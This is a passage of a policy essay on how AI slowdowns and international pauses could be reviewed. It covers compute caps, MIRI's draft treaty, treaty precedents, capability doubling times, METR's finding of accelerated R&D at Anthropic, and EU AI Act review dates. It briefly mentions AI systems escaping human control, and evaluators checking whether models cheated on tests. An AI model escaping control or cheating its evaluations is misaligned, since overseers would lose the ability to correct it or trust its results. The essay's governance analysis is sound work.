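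Larsen and Dean offer a later version of this option, in which companies would log every computing job, sort them into capability work and other work, and publish the totals after an independent audit. In their illustration, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's compute, and most of the freed compute goes to customers. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a rapid run of AI-driven progress, by about a year.

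Such a cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, when new models contribute more. elifland and romeo consider the cap as good as a waiting period or slightly better, and would combine the two if politics allowed. But Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks limits on inputs such as compute are fairly easy to game. For example, a company could pay an outside firm to generate training data, and that firm's computing would count as serving a customer. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying such data, which would give auditors another rule to check.

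### When should the limits begin, and how tight should they be?

The AI Futures Project would begin with its full pause, a measure it regards as a stopgap and the one that takes the least preparation. The government would then move to either compute shares or the nine-month rule, and adjust whichever it chose as it measured how fast capabilities were growing. The group is confident that strict limits should apply by the time a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030.

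The Institute for Progress would also wait for a trigger. It would set thresholds for how far companies have automated AI research, and encourage a company to shift resources elsewhere only after it crossed one. This avoids slowing AI down before there is a reason to. But Leicht warns that passing a bill could take longer than building a generation of models, so Congress would have to enact the limits before the trigger is reached. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by felipecalerof, recommends a cap that rises over time at a rate the government can change, because nobody can predict when a slowdown will be most valuable. Congress could pass a loose cap early and let an agency tighten it.

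The AI Futures Project's most ambitious option would directly cap each company's risk of causing a catastrophe. Several outside assessors would estimate that risk over a coming period, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1 percent existential risk per month. Companies could then choose how to stay below it, for example by using a slower method that is easier to monitor. The group admits that 1 percent per month is enormous. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

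A monthly ceiling also does not limit total risk. If three companies each ran an independent 1 percent risk every month, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 42 percent after 18 months and 60 percent after 30. A slower process could therefore be more dangerous under this rule, unless the ceiling fell over time or the law also set a limit for the whole period. No one can currently tell a 1 percent monthly risk from a 3 percent one. The AI Futures Project has itself become less supportive of the idea. In a more recent post, which Lifland links to, the group argues that such risk-based limits are not the right way to slow AI down at present.

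### Capture and pressure on the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, considers the regulator the weakest part of Amodei's plan. Freedom Bunker reports Le Pogam's complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to write rules that only they can afford to follow.

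The concern about cost is weaker for these two designs than for a general licensing law. A waiting period would bind only companies with frontier models, so a newcomer still catching up would not have to wait. The Rolling Thresholds plan likewise exempts smaller models. Le Pogam's concern about the officials is stronger, because an agency that can lengthen the wait "substantially" could do so for one company and spare its rival. Congress could reduce that risk by setting a maximum extension and requiring the agency to publish its reasons. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for blocking a model, though Lifland thinks disputed judgment calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

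The Rolling Thresholds plan has more detailed protections. The regulator could not judge a model's politics or control how people used it after approval. Its staff would have to sell any related investments and wait before taking jobs in the industry. Fist, Khan and colleagues are more cautious in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They would avoid any new regulatory apparatus likely to be misused, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies, and they are not sure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm.

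Even an honest regulator would come under pressure to approve models on time. The Rolling Thresholds plan requires it to keep to the schedule, which protects companies from endless delay but gives officials a reason to hurry. The rule on postponement adds to the pressure, because if the regulator rejected every model, the whole industry would wait for the next increase, so all the companies would want it to approve at least one. One reader of the plan fears the opposite, that as models approach superintelligence, all of them will be at least somewhat dangerous and a cautious regulator might never approve another. Both outcomes are possible because the plan does not state how much evidence of danger is too much. Publishing the pass marks on January 1, before seeing any of the models, would make it harder for the regulator to lower them in December or to keep raising them indefinitely.

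A waiting period ends without anyone's approval, so the agency would face pressure when deciding whether to extend it. If evaluators found a serious fault on day 85 of a 90-day wait, the agency would have five days to justify an extension to a company with a great deal of money at stake. Congress could require evaluators to report their findings by day 60, but METR's nine-week review suggests that they would have to start before the model had finished training.

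## How would an international pause be reviewed?

A country that pauses AI development can use its own legislature, agencies and courts to review the decision. Countries that pause together would have to create a body to review the pause and decide how much any one government could block. The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with present methods would cause human extinction.

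MIRI's plan has two versions. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares' 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a November 2025 paper by MIRI's Technical Governance Team. Both would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the compute the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and put runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. They differ mainly in who makes the decisions.

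The book's draft treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with three parts. A conference of all member countries would meet at least once a year, with special sessions "as required", to set policy and the budget. An Executive Council of 15 countries would make most decisions between conferences. A Technical Secretariat, led by a Director-General, would monitor compliance and propose changes to the limits. Every three years, the members would hold a review conference to assess whether the treaty was achieving its purpose.

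The November paper keeps the three-year review conference but drops the yearly one and gives control to the United States and China.

| | Book's draft | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly conference | All members, one vote each | None |
| Executive Council | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries | United States and China at first |
| If the council lacks consensus | Majority vote after 24 hours | Proposal fails |
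| Three-year review conference | All members meet | Council convenes it and invites all members |
| Amending the treaty | No member may object | Council must agree unanimously |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 12 months |

The paper argues that the agreement will be easier to adapt if fewer governments have to approve each change, and that any workable deal will probably reflect American and Chinese power. But other countries would have to put their large chip clusters under supervision without a vote on the rules, which may make them less willing to join.

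### Thirty days to confirm an emergency change

A limit on compute can become outdated suddenly. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. After another discovery of that size, a training run of 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP could produce a model that used to take 10²⁴ FLOP.

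Under both versions, if waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of banned research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

Suppose researchers publish such a discovery and the Director-General lowers the limit to 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP on June 1. Under the book's draft, the council first seeks consensus. If it finds none within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. If nine countries vote to keep the lower limit, four vote against and two abstain, it stays. A quorum is ten members, so as few as six votes could be enough. Under the November paper, the United States and China must both agree to keep the lower limit. If either refuses, the limit returns to 10²⁴ FLOP on July 1, although the discovery remains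 public. Neither version forbids the Director-General to issue the same change again the next day, so a 30-day change could be renewed indefinitely.

The 24-hour rule resembles one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters modeled much of the agency. The convention's members must also delay a contested vote for a day while the chair seeks consensus, but they then need a two-thirds majority. The book's draft makes a decision easier to reach, which helps when the council needs to tighten a limit quickly.

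The simple majority is less suitable for loosening limits. The drafters made formal amendments difficult partly so that members could not relax the thresholds under short-term pressure, but changing a threshold does not require an amendment. If the Secretariat proposed it, eight of the 15 council members could raise the limit for everyone. Letting a single medical project exceed the limit would take a two-thirds vote. The November paper prevents a majority from weakening the limits, but lets one government undo an emergency restriction. A better rule would let a simple majority keep a tighter limit and require a larger majority to loosen it.

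### What the reviewers would know

The council would have more evidence than most reviewers had in earlier pauses. Member countries would update a register of their large AI chip clusters every 90 days. Anyone planning a supervised training run would submit its code and an estimate of its compute. The agency could then test the finished models to see how much ability a given amount of compute now produces, and whether the limits needed to change. It would also watch for new prompting methods that make old models more capable. But neither version sets dates for these tests or requires the results to be ready before a conference.

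The versions also have different rules for supervised runs. Under the book's draft, a run may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend this period by giving notice, as many times as it likes. MIRI's *Summary* of the November paper describes a stricter rule, under which American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve.

Cheating is harder to investigate. A country that suspected another of secret training could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the site. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's approval. Under the book's draft, the council could approve a visit by majority vote. Under the November paper it would need consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. The paper partly makes up for this by having both countries verify compliance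 independently through their intelligence services and giving them everything the technical body learns, so each could discover that the other was cheating even if the council never said so.

Reviewers would also have to keep checking whether the inspections were still good enough. Gan points out that installed compute keeps growing during a pause, so a country training in secret would reach the frozen frontier sooner, even if the gap between the two countries had not changed. An inspection method that takes six months to detect cheating might be adequate in the first year and too slow in the fifth.

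### How the halt would end

Both versions have unlimited duration, so the halt would continue even if a review conference failed. The paper calls for the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. It says a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

They suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

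- Alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous models.
- A single, globally monitored project carries out further development cautiously.

Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power, but these appear only in the paper's explanation of the plan. Its articles on duration and revision contain no test for ending the halt and assign nobody to apply one.

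Members would therefore have to amend the agreement to permit superintelligence. Under the November paper, the United States and China could together amend it. Under the book's draft, a single member could block the amendment, a much stricter requirement than the three-quarters majority rule that has kept the whaling moratorium in place. The halt might instead end gradually, as the council raised the thresholds while the formal ban on superintelligence remained.

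Some conditions could be made more precise. Finke describes a test for misuse in which people with a strong incentive to succeed get a fixed amount of time to make a model produce harmful content. A treaty could require a model to withstand such a test for, say, 1,000 hours. Nobody has an equally clear test for whether a superintelligence would stay under human control, and losing that control is the danger that worries MIRI most.

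A government that wanted the halt to end sooner could leave the agreement. Under both versions, its own judgment that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests would be sufficient grounds, but it would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During those 12 months, it would have to disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or hand them over. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other countries could still use sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military force.

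These terms are much harsher than those of existing arms treaties, and the country most likely to leave would also be the least likely to comply. The drafters acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger methods, such as chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses, but leave them out of the treaty. Without such a method, a departing country would have a year to hide its hardware.

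MIRI does not expect governments to accept all this at once. The paper outlines steps that begin with a joint American and Chinese declaration, followed by secure communication channels, yearly confidential disclosures about the most consequential AI systems, and advance notice of large training runs. The yearly disclosures would themselves be a modest review, and the two governments could begin them without agreeing to stop anything.

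### Other designs for an international pause

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an earlier proposal with more frequent reviews and a simpler structure. It would also ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban's threshold, which Miotti expects them to lower as algorithms improve. They would test their plans for stopping a dangerous training run at regular intervals, and could withdraw with six months' notice.

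Miotti's treaty would take effect soon after two countries had ratified it, but by then they would only have promised to negotiate an agency. Once it existed, the agency would adjust the thresholds, and could lift the moratorium if it had "compelling evidence" that superintelligence could be built and used safely. The treaty leaves open who would change the thresholds before the agency exists and how many votes the yearly conference would need. A separate panel should decide whether to lift the moratorium, because the agency would also research how to control powerful AI and so would be judging its own work.

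Under the proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a finding of danger would start a pause. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes the treaty, which would require strict oversight of any model above a compute threshold. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's security and how the company was run. According to the Existential Risk Observatory, the campaign group behind the proposal, an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

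The institutes could act whenever the evidence changed, but a finding that starts a pause does not set a date for reviewing it. Governments would also need to settle how many institutes must agree to a pause, and whether the same number must agree before development resumes. They would need to define "unacceptable" too. US nuclear regulators have a numerical goal of less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to a reactor's core, but compliance with a similar goal for AI would be as hard to measure as compliance with the AI Futures Project's monthly risk cap. Because the treaty would need both the United States and China, the two governments would have to trust each other's institutes.

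More than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" in October 2026. Chip factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the researchers, told Nautilus that the pause might last about ten years and that the plan assumes the United States and China would both want a pause if each could verify that the other had stopped. Cheating would be hard to hide because a frontier training run takes so much hardware. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra.

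In a commentary in Mint, Fithian, Holliday and a colleague estimated that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They named no reviewer or review date, but the plan would need both, because someone would have to approve the models that the new chips could run and supervise the "scientific preserves" where researchers could still use training chips openly.

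In a hardwired pause, the most important review would come just before companies' old training chips were phased out. Until then, companies could resume within days of a decision to lift the pause. Afterward, they would have to wait for factories to make new chips. That delay would protect the pause from a sudden change of government, but it would also make a mistake slow to correct.

Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040. The two governments would still need reviews well before 2040 to decide whether to keep that date.

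### What happened when nuclear reviews failed

MIRI's proposed review conference is based on those of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. The treaty's members, now about 190, meet every five years to review it. MIRI chose a three-year interval because AI changes faster, and thinks it may need to be shorter still. It notes that members have never amended the nuclear treaty but have adapted it through agreements at these conferences.

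Review conferences for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have reached agreement only some of the time. By custom, the members adopt a final document by consensus, so any one of them can block it. In 2010 they agreed on a 64-point action plan. In 2015 they failed because the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan for a conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East. In August 2022 Russia alone blocked the final text, which referred to the Ukrainian nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia that Russian forces had occupied. Neither dispute was about whether the treaty's basic limits were right. An AI review conference could likewise fail because of a war or a trade dispute, even if every member agreed about AI.

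The nuclear treaty stayed in force after both failures, and inspections went on. The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is older than the treaty and has its own budget and separate inspection agreements with each country. Its 35-member board meets several times a year and can decide by vote. In June 2025, the board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. Under a consensus rule, any of the three opponents could have prevented that finding. But the inspectors still needed Iran's cooperation, which Iran suspended a few weeks later, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

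The review conferences were less successful when they needed new promises. Those in 2015 and 2022 produced no new agreed steps on disarmament, the part of the bargain that matters most to many countries without nuclear weapons. Those countries had more leverage in 1995, because the treaty required its members to decide after 25 years how long to extend it. They agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for a stronger review process and commitments on disarmament and the Middle East. An AI treaty with unlimited duration from the start would not give its smaller members that leverage.

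Leaving the rules unchanged would be more dangerous for an AI treaty than for the nuclear one. The amount of uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb changes little from decade to decade, so inspectors can keep applying much the same rules after a failed review conference. A fixed compute limit would become looser over time, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same compute. An AI treaty could survive a failed conference only if the council kept adjusting the limits in the meantime.

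### A treaty with reviews but no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how little a review conference can do without an agency to carry out inspections. The convention took effect in 1975 and has no inspectors. Its members held review conferences in 1980, 1986 and 1991 while the Soviet Union, a founding member, secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. The United States raised suspicions about an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk at the time of the first conference, but the members had no way to inspect the site. Russia admitted to the program in 1992.

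Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange information each year about their laboratories and disease outbreaks. MIRI cites these exchanges as an example of how conferences can strengthen a treaty that is hard to amend. The example is weak, because nobody checks the reports and many countries do not submit them.

From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would expose American secrets. At the review conference that December, the United States also proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. The members could not reach consensus and suspended the conference for a year.

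When they returned in 2002, they agreed on something much smaller, a series of yearly meetings on topics such as national laws and the security of dangerous germs. The members have continued these meetings in various forms. Officials and scientists used them to stay in contact and exchange advice, but for most of that time members could not make decisions there. In 2006 the members created an Implementation Support Unit, initially with three staff, to organize the meetings and collect the yearly reports. After another review conference achieved little in 2016, members took another year to agree on a new program of meetings. In 2022 they set up a working group on strengthening the convention and gave the support unit one more position.

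The unit handled the convention's routine work, but three or four people could not inspect laboratories or assess new technology for more than 180 countries. An AI treaty with a staff that small could still hold its conferences on time, but its members would have almost no reliable information to discuss.

### Votes, money and a permanent staff

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better test of the book's draft, because it has a similar conference, council and secretariat, and its members can vote. In June 2018, a special session of its conference voted 82 to 24 to let the secretariat identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, over Russia's opposition. The next two review conferences, in November 2018 and in 2023, failed to agree on a final document. The inspectors kept working despite this, and in July 2023 they confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last of the world's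 declared chemical weapons.

Under both the nuclear and chemical treaties, the work that continued after a failed conference already had a legal mandate, a permanent staff and a regular budget, and a smaller body could decide by vote. The book's draft provides all of these. All members would pay for the agency under a fixed scale, and the council could act by majority.

The November paper's proposal is more vulnerable because the members of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would pay for the technical body and have to adopt its budget by consensus. After a serious quarrel, either government could leave the halt formally in force but stop its verification by refusing to approve the next budget. A rule that last year's budget continues until the council adopts a new one would remove that veto, but the council would still need both governments to pay.

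## How often should reviews take place?

How often reviewers need to meet depends on how much changes between meetings. A capability that doubles every *D* months grows by a factor of 2^(*I*/*D*) in *I* months. With a doubling time of five months, it grows about 2.3-fold in six months, 5.3-fold in a year and 147-fold in three years, which is the interval between conferences in MIRI's proposed treaty.

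| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | In 6 months | In a year | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0× | 4.0× | 16× | 4,096× |
| 5 months | 1.5× | 2.3× | 5.3× | 147× |
| 7 months | 1.3× | 1.8× | 3.3× | 35× |

Drafters can also choose an interval by deciding how much change they will accept between reviews. To limit capability growth to threefold between meetings, reviewers must meet every 1.6 doubling times. That is every eight months if the doubling time is five months, and slightly more often than every five months if it is three. An error in the doubling time matters little over a quarter, but over three years the table's estimates differ by a factor of more than 100.

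### How fast are capabilities growing?

Most published doubling times refer to an AI agent's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given chance of success, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR developed the measure for software tasks and revised its estimates in January 2026 in *Time Horizon 1.1*. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, applies the measure to tasks such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a third set of estimates, from the safety research firm Lyptus Research.

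| Estimate | Skill | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Software | Since 2019 | 196 days |
| METR | Software | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| METR | Software | Since 2024 | 89 days |
| AISI | Cyberattack | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyberattack | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyberattack | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |

All three groups find that growth has sped up. AISI's estimate was still eight months in November 2025. The next two models it tested, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than even the faster trend predicted.

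The exact doubling times depend on the tasks used to measure them. When METR added, removed and corrected tasks, its doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because its estimates for older models went down and those for recent models went up. Both METR and AISI are also running out of hard tasks. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even though AISI limited how much text the model could process. The doubling times therefore describe progress up to about the spring of 2026. To base review dates on them, a government would first have to fund harder tests.

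### METR's finding at Anthropic

Better evidence about the following months comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

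The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes around 80 percent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considers that share very uncertain too. In informal polls, employees said that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers little weight because employees had put little thought into them, and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

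The doubling could be an overestimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, and more automation could speed it up further. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the removal makes METR's work harder to check but argues that the details could show other developers how to go faster. An official reviewer would need the removed evidence, even if the public did not get it.

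If METR is right, Anthropic now makes about as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year. Under METR's wider range, the equivalent is eight to 18 months at the old rate. If the rate has doubled, a legislature that chose six-month reviews based on the old rate would need one every three months to see the same amount of change each time.

Few people predicted this. thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that Anthropic's estimate about six weeks before METR's report was at least 1.5 times. A law that fixed the review interval for several years would depend on forecasts like these. A safer law would set a maximum interval and let the reviewer choose an earlier date at the end of each review.

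### What still changes during a pause

These growth rates apply while companies are still developing stronger models. If a pause works, frontier capability stops growing, and the same formula would produce far too many reviews. But a given limit on training compute still allows stronger models as algorithms improve.

MIRI's estimate for cluster sizes implies that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a fixed limit becomes 1.7 times looser after six months, three times looser after a year and 27 times looser after three years. If a treaty set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, three years later a legal training run of that size could achieve what would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start.

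The threefold figure may be too low if AI does more of the research. Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in compute, which suggests that its methods are improving faster than before. If algorithms cut the compute needed ninefold a year, the limit would be 729 times looser after three years. A pause that also stopped research on algorithms would slow this loosening, but inspectors would find a ban on research much harder to enforce than a limit on large training runs.

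Drafters could handle the predictable part of this by having the limit fall automatically by a factor of 1.7 every six months, or about threefold a year. Reviewers would then only need to check whether threefold was still the right rate. If the true rate were fourfold, the limit would be a third too high after a year, which is a small enough error for a yearly review to correct.

An automatic adjustment would not remove the danger from chips that accumulate during the pause. If hardware grew fourfold in a year, as in Gan's figure, and algorithms became three times as good, a company that broke the pause after that year would have 12 times the effective compute it had at the start. Reviewers should therefore track how quickly someone could break out of the pause, as well as what existing models can do.

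### Balancing the cost of reviews against the cost of waiting

More frequent reviews catch problems sooner but cost more. Engineers have a standard rule for the same trade-off when inspecting machines that can fail unnoticed.

Let *T* be the interval in years and *c* the cost of one review, so that reviews cost *c*/*T* a year. Harmful changes arrive at random at a rate of λ a year, and each does damage at a rate of *k* a year until a review finds it. On average, a change occurs halfway between two reviews and continues for *T*/2 years. The total yearly cost is therefore

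*c*/*T* + λ*kT*/2.

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −*c*/*T*² + λ*k*/2, equals zero, which gives

*T* = √(2*c*/λ*k*).

As an invented example, suppose a review costs $1 million, two harmful changes occur each year, and each causes $16 million in damage a year until reviewers find it. The best interval is then √(2/32) years, or three months.

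| Interval | Reviews per year | Yearly cost of reviews | Yearly damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 | $12.0 million | $1.3 million | $13.3 million |
| 3 months | 4 | $4.0 million | $4.0 million | $8.0 million |
| 6 months | 2 | $2.0 million | $8.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 1 year | 1 | $1.0 million | $16.0 million | $17.0 million |

Nobody knows λ or *k* for frontier AI, but the answer is not very sensitive to them. An interval twice as long as the best one raises the total cost by only 25 percent. The rule is also less demanding than the growth formula because it takes a square root. If harmful changes arrived twice as often, the best interval would fall from 91 days to 65. It would fall to 46 only if each change also did damage twice as fast.

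The rule assumes that a review takes no time, but damage continues while reviewers work. If they needed nine weeks, about as long as METR took to review Anthropic's August risk report, the delay would add $5.5 million to the example's annual damage, whatever the interval. Finishing in two weeks would prevent $4.3 million of that. Once the interval is roughly right, speeding up each review therefore prevents more damage than adjusting the schedule.

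Two weeks is close to the minimum time needed to gather some of the evidence. METR could in theory run about 1,000 tests for a time-horizon estimate in a day, but says the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Staff have to connect the model to suitable tools, restart failed runs and check whether the model cheated. Deeper investigations take longer. METR spent 11 weeks on one at Anthropic, and over roughly the same period the company finished training two more internal models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Reviewers who start collecting evidence only after a review opens will often be judging a model that the company has already replaced.

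### Harm that a later review cannot undo

The inspection rule works for damage that can be stopped once somebody notices it. A reviewer who finds that a chatbot is helping fraudsters can order the company to fix it, which will reduce the next month's losses. No reviewer can contain the damage this way after a thief has copied a model's weights or an AI system has escaped human control, so finding out in three weeks instead of three months may make no difference.

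The formula gives an absurd answer in such cases. If each event causes its full loss *L* immediately, the yearly cost becomes *c*/*T* + λ*L*. Reviews no longer reduce the damage, so the yearly cost is lowest if none are ever held. The mistake is to assume that reviews happen after the event. The AI Futures Project makes the same point about extinction-level risks, so its risk assessors would look ahead instead of back.

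The check therefore has to come before each dangerous step. Suppose a company takes 20 such steps, each with a 1 percent chance of irreversible disaster. Without checks, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18 percent. If a check before each step prevents four out of five disasters, the chance falls to about 4 percent. A quarterly review of past steps could reduce the risk only by stopping the company from taking further steps.

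The number of these checks depends on how often companies take risky steps, such as starting a large training run, giving a new model access to internal systems or releasing it. A company that finishes a new internal model every month or two would need checks more often than any of the schedules above provide. Because a training run can produce a more capable model than anyone expected, the reviewer should also approve a plan for stopping the run partway. The AI Futures Project wants companies to prepare for unexpectedly capable models.

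### Dates, compute or capability?

Calendar reviews have practical advantages. Evaluators can hire staff and reserve computing time in advance, and a company cannot avoid a review by disputing a measurement. But the interval between reviews stays the same even if progress speeds up. If the pace of progress doubles, a six-month schedule allows twice as much change between reviews, and no one is required to check for it until the next review.

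A compute trigger requires a review when a training run passes a certain size. Officials can apply it before the run starts, which makes it a good check on a dangerous step. But it would have missed the change at Anthropic, because training compute did not grow faster than before. The company tests based on *effective* compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms, avoided this problem in principle, but only the company could calculate those improvements.

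A capability trigger most closely tracks what reviewers care about. For example, a rule could require a review whenever a company's best model, including unreleased ones, gained seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI measured a rate of 14 points a year, which would mean a review every six months. If that rate doubled, reviews would come every three months without a change in the law.

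However, seven points may not always represent the same gain in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on an online forum, argues that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much. A small gain in score might accompany a huge gain in real ability, or almost none. This is also a good reason not to read a doubling of time horizon as a doubling of danger.

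Companies can also improve a model without giving it a new name. AISI had already tested Mythos Preview when it received a later version. That version was the first to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on a small company's network, and succeeded in three of ten attempts. A review trigger that applied only to new releases would have missed this improvement. Regular testing would catch it, so even a capability trigger depends on scheduled tests.

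Using all three triggers makes sense, with a review held as soon as any one of them is met. A law could require a review at least every three months, an earlier one after a seven-point capability gain, and approval before any run above a compute threshold. The calendar would ensure a review even if a bad test missed a gain, and the capability trigger would bring the review forward if progress suddenly accelerated.

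Thresholds for when pacing should begin also depend on regular measurement, so Fist and colleagues want companies to disclose how far they have automated particular research tasks. Companies now either disclose most of that information voluntarily or keep it secret.

### Review dates in European law

The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on dates. Article 112 of the text adopted in 2024 requires the European Commission to carry out these reviews:

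| Subject | First due | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of banned practices and high-risk uses | 2025 | Every year |
| High-risk categories, transparency duties and supervision | August 2, 2028 | Every four years |
| The act as a whole | August 2, 2029 | Every four years |
| Enforcement | August 2, 2031 | No repeat |

These are review clauses, so the act stays in force whatever the Commission finds.

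In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up their authorities. Legislators still chose new fixed dates instead of waiting until the standards were ready.

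The delay leaves the Commission less experience to review. The 2024 text gave it two years to observe the first group of high-risk duties before its August 2028 report. With the same report date, it would now have eight months for the first group and none for the second, whose duties begin the day the report is due. Legislators who postpone a rule should check whether its first review still comes late enough to be useful.

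The act's most important threshold for frontier models is 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The act presumes that a model above this threshold poses systemic risk, and gives its developer extra safety duties. The Commission must update the threshold "when necessary", but the act sets no separate deadline for this. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, by August 2028 developers will need only about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP to match the performance that took 10²⁵ FLOP when the act entered into force.

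The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, has much shorter intervals. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year and, with some exceptions, to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Between full assessments they run lighter tests, triggered by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or wider access to the model. Under the act, the Commission's AI Office is to encourage reviews of the code itself "as appropriate", with no set date for revising it.

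A four-year review is reasonable for questions such as which authority should supervise whom. It is far too slow for judging model abilities, since a capability that doubles every five months grows almost 800-fold in four years. The six-month reports are better suited to tracking abilities, although they mostly cover models already on the market.

### What deadlines do to reviewers

A deadline can also make the decision worse. The best evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new drugs can be sold. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for accepting target dates for its reviews. From 1997, the target was ten months for a standard application and six months for a priority one, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The agency promised to meet it for 90 percent of new drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications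 Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

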